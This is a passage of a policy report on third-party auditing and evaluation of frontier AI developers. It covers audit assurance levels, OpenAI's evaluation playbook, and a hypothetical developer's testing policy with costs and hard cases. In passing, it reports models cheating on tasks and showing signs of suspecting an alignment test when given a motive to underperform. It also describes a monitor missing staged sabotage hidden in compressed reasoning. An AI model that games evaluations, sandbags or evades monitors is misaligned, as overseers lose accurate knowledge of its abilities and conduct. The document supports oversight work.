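| 1, limited | One system, for weeks or a few months | Queries to several versions, the chain of thought, filters on or off, some documents and interviews | Standard tests found no glaring problem | Abilities that are hard to draw out, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment |
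| 2, moderate | One or more systems and the company's practices, for months | Grey-box access, samples of training and testing records, incident reports, staff in several departments | In the areas sampled, the company did the tests it claims and followed its own rules | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, skilled fraud |
| 3, high | The whole company, for years | White-box access, all relevant staff and records, continuous monitoring | The auditor's conclusion is very likely true, and major hidden training runs are unlikely | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
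| 4, very high | The whole company, continuously, on the assumption that it may cheat | Hardware checks, tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | The claim holds even against a determined attempt to deceive | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all developers whose models are within about a year of the best, and level 2 soon for the leading developers. In January 2026, they thought level 2 would be achievable by mid-year. They thought level 3 might be achievable in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment. METR's access at Anthropic and Apollo's four months at OpenAI have some features of level 2, though neither organisation claims to be auditing the whole company.

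The levels are a proposal, and nobody has tested whether audits at higher levels find more. Some of the people who proposed them work for organisations that already assess models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in more auditing. The levels are still useful to someone who doubts the details, because they distinguish an audit that found no problem in three weeks from one that would have found a problem if it existed.

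### What OpenAI and the evaluators each recommend

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is about whether a result is correct. It asks evaluators to specify whether they are testing what a model can do, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with another model. Each kind of test needs a different harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. A comparison needs the same harness or set of harnesses for every model, while a test of what one model can do needs the harness with which it performs best.

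Tests can greatly underestimate or overestimate what a model can do. In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) improved its performance by up to 59%, and it was still improving at the limit. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours once reviewers excluded successes that came from cheating.

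A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to understand that a high score might block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. OpenAI wants evaluators to report such complications alongside the score.

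The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum and is mostly about independence. According to Brundage and colleagues, it bars payment that depends on the results, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and has them choose their own methods and criteria for success. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of developers, recommends outside assessments "where appropriate". The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) offers guidance for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

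OpenAI and the evaluators disagree mainly about who decides, and less about what good science is. OpenAI advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent. That is compatible with AEF-1 if evaluators can add their own tests, but not if OpenAI dismisses results from any other setup. OpenAI's list of what reports should contain is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", and the playbook doesn't name anyone to judge them. Brundage and colleagues want an independent arbitrator, and they want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason.

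They also differ on what to examine. The playbook covers tests of models and safeguards, while Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assess the company as a whole. A developer worries about incompetent tests by evaluators, and evaluators worry about tests that the developer controls, so a policy needs to protect against both.

### A policy for an invented developer

Suppose a developer called Alder has $500 million in annual revenue, releases two major models a year and keeps their parameters secret. Its policy starts with four rules that apply at every stage:

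- **The internal red team reports to the board's safety committee.** Managers responsible for sales can't change its findings or cut its budget.
- **A panel with no ties to Alder chooses the outside testers.** Alder pays a fixed sum into a fund each year, and the panel hires testers for three releases at a time.
- **A referee settles disputes.** Alder and the panel jointly appoint this person for two years. The referee can read any disputed material under an NDA and must rule within five business days. The contracts make the ruling binding.
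- **Outside testers can always publish their conclusions.** Alder can remove only trade secrets, personal data, legally privileged material, and details that would help an attacker. The testers declare each removal and explain how it affects their conclusions.

The table sets out the rest.

| | Training | Use inside the company | Release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Internal red team and two embedded outsiders | Internal red team attacks the model; outsiders attack the system that monitors it | Internal red team, two outside organisations, and a government institute for weapons risks | Internal red team after each update; an outside organisation every quarter; any user |
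| With what access? | Checkpoints, code and training records | The model, the monitor and records of past alerts | The finished product, a version without safeguards, and the chain of thought | Ordinary accounts, with higher limits for approved researchers |
| For how long? | Throughout, with a formal test every four weeks | 15 business days before more than 50 employees can use the model | 20 business days, plus 5 after any major change | Continuously |
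| How does Alder protect secrets? | Outsiders work on site, on Alder's computers | The same, after Alder removes personal data | Remote access, or an enclave for the most sensitive tests; Alder doesn't record the questions | Users report flaws privately first |
| Who gets the full report? | The safety committee and the engineers who need it | The same people, and any regulator entitled to it | The same as for internal use | Alder and any other developer with the same flaw |
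| What do outsiders and Alder publish? | A summary at release, or after a year if there is no release | The number and type of serious incidents, every six months | The testers' own reports, on release day | Flaws after 90 days, without hazardous details; a list of earlier findings that no longer apply |
| What might the referee decide? | Whether Alder must grant more access | Whether the testing is complete | Whether a redaction is justified | Whether Alder wrongly suspended a researcher |

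The limit of 50 employees matters because a model can do harm before its release. A small group can try it, but Alder can't give it to everyone before bringing in outside testers. The list of expired findings follows a suggestion by Brundage and colleagues that a certificate should lapse when the facts behind it change. If Alder gives the model a new tool, it should no longer present a reassuring result from the old version as current on its website.

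The referee can sometimes order a substitute for more access. Goyal and colleagues argue that access, data and computing power are partly interchangeable, so a developer that won't reveal a model's inner layers might offer many more queries instead. In their experiments, this substitution worked for measuring unequal treatment but not for detecting swapped answers, so the testers would have to show which kind of question they were asking.

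A policy like this can still fail through vague wording. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' written safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and seven companies got zero for internal audit. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, and some weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. Alder's policy should therefore use "must", and any change to it should apply only to models whose training hasn't started.

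The same study gives some reason for optimism, because developers wouldn't have to invent everything. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 companies would score 54% overall and 75% on governance. However, the scores are based on what companies promised in writing and don't measure what they did.

### Three hard cases

#### An adverse finding that rests on a trade secret

Alder develops a cheaper training method that makes its models' reasoning shorter and harder to read. The embedded evaluators find that Alder's monitor misses 10% of staged sabotage attempts when the reasoning is ordinary, but 50% when it is compressed. About a fifth of the model's work inside Alder involves compressed reasoning. Alder says that publishing these findings would reveal its training method.

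Alder may offer to publish the average instead. If sabotage were equally likely in all the work, the monitor would miss 18% of attempts (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50%). That figure is accurate, but it hides the fact that the monitor misses half of the attempts in one kind of work. Under the policy, the evaluators can publish both rates and state that a training choice causes the difference, and Alder can remove the description of the method.

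If Alder argues that even the words "compressed reasoning" would help a rival, the referee reads the full evidence and decides. The referee could also ask another expert, under the same NDA, to check the evaluators' explanation, since the public can't. If Alder won't show the evidence to the referee either, the evaluators should report that Alder prevented them from verifying the monitor's safety.

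The public could still be at risk, because other developers may be using a similar method without knowing its danger, and a warning specific enough to help them might reveal the secret. The evaluators could tell a government institute, which could test other companies' models for the same problem without explaining why, but only if the contract permits this disclosure from the start.

#### Five days before the release

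Training takes longer than planned, a competitor is about to launch, and Alder's sales team has already announced a date. The outside testers have five business days instead of 20.

Suppose a team has a 10% chance each day of finding a serious flaw. It has a 41% chance of finding the flaw within five days (1 − 0.9⁵) and an 88% chance within 20 days (1 − 0.9²⁰). Alder might suggest hiring four teams for five days each. If the teams worked independently, the chance that at least one found the flaw would also be 88%, but in practice they would all spend the first days learning how the model works, and probably try the same obvious attacks.

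By default, the policy delays the release. Alder can avoid some of the delay by giving testers a nearly finished version 15 days earlier and using the last five days to test what has changed. The embedded evaluators can help too, because they have followed the model through training. But if Alder changes the model substantially in the last week, the earlier results may not apply.

The safety committee can allow two exceptions, one for a minor update to a model that outsiders have already tested and one for an urgent security repair, when waiting would leave users exposed. In either case, Alder must publish the reason and the number of days the testers had. It can't describe five days of testing as a completed assessment, since even level 1 of the scheme by Brundage and colleagues typically takes a few weeks. A competitor's launch doesn't justify an exception, because Alder would then qualify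 for one at almost every release.

#### An evaluator who joins a rival

After eight months inside Alder, one of the embedded evaluators accepts a job with a competitor. She has seen the new training method. Her NDA still binds her, but Alder would have trouble proving that she had used the method.

The policy sets a one-year wait before embedded evaluators can do related technical work for another developer, and the fund pays their salary during that year. Testers who saw only a model's answers don't have to wait. Alder may not be able to enforce the waiting period, because California, where several leading developers are based, voids most contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. The salary gives evaluators a reason to comply, but a rival could easily offer more.

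Alder should therefore also limit what each evaluator learns. One of the pair could study the training method while the other studies the monitor, and both could keep their notes on Alder's computers. A leak would then do less damage, but each evaluator would have more trouble connecting a strange result in the monitor with a change in training. When something seems wrong, the referee's outside expert could look at both the training method and the monitor.

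Her findings also need protection, because Alder may claim that she was harsh to please her new employer. The policy requires evaluators to disclose job talks with any developer as soon as the talks begin and to stop working on the assessment. A colleague then checks the conclusions she reached in the previous six months against the evidence. Alder can't use her departure as a reason to withdraw the report.

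People will also move from developers to auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest using developers' recent employees as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor who has no such ties.

### What it would cost, and who would do it

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. If each of Alder's two releases needs a level 1 audit and its embedded evaluation is roughly equivalent to a level 2 audit, outside testing costs at least $1.6 million to $2.2 million a year. That is under half a percent of Alder's revenue, but it excludes the internal red team, the referee, computing and the second outside organisation at each release.

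Delay could easily cost more than the auditors' fees. If a new model would raise Alder's sales by 10%, each month of waiting costs about $4 million in revenue. Delay is therefore likely to be the main threat to the policy, which is why testing should start during training.

The shortage of testers is harder to solve with money. Suppose ten developers adopted Alder's policy. They would need 20 embedded evaluators and 40 outside release tests a year (ten developers, two releases each, two organisations per release). A team that spends 20 business days testing and another 20 preparing and writing can do about six tests a year, so seven teams would be enough if the releases were evenly spaced. With six people per team, plus the embedded evaluators, the total is about 60 specialists. Hiring that many could be difficult, since METR alone struggles to hire, and developers often release models within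 weeks of one another, which could require more teams.

The European Commission's banking rules normally require an external team to have a manager with five years' experience in this kind of testing and two members with at least two years each. Few AI red teamers could meet an equivalent standard. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire testers who don't meet the requirements if it reduces the resulting risks and records how. An AI policy could allow the same if the published report describes the testers' experience. The panel should also save the scarcest testers for work that needs access to the company, and leave tests of released products to the much larger group who can do them with an ordinary account.

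### Small developers

For a company with $10 million in revenue, Alder's minimum bill would be 16 to 22% of that revenue. Applying the full policy to every company could leave the market to those that can afford it, whose models also pose the greatest risks.

The European Union's banking law exempts the smallest firms from the advanced tests and lets several firms share one test of a common IT supplier. AI policymakers could adopt both ideas. Many small companies build products on someone else's model, so they could rely on the tests of that model and pay only to test what they have changed. A group of them could hire one team to attack a feature they all use, such as a tool that lets the model read email.

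A developer's size isn't a reliable guide to how dangerous its model is, however. A company with 20 employees could fine-tune a powerful model on virology and create a serious risk. The exemption should depend mainly on what the model can do. A small developer with a dangerous model should get help paying for the test from a public or pooled fund instead of permission to skip it.

### When the parameters are public

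If Alder published its models' parameters, many of the measures for protecting secrets would become unnecessary. Anyone could inspect the model, fine-tune it and repeat someone else's experiment, and testers could test the model on secret questions using their own computers. Alder might still want to protect its training methods and data, so the embedded evaluators would need the same confidentiality rules.

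Testing before release would matter more, because Alder couldn't recall copies of the model. Alder's filters would offer little protection, since users could run the model without them. Outsiders would also need to test whether fine-tuning could restore abilities that Alder had tried to remove, and twenty business days might be too few for this. The 90-day wait before publishing a flaw would achieve less too, because people could keep using the old version after Alder released a repaired one.
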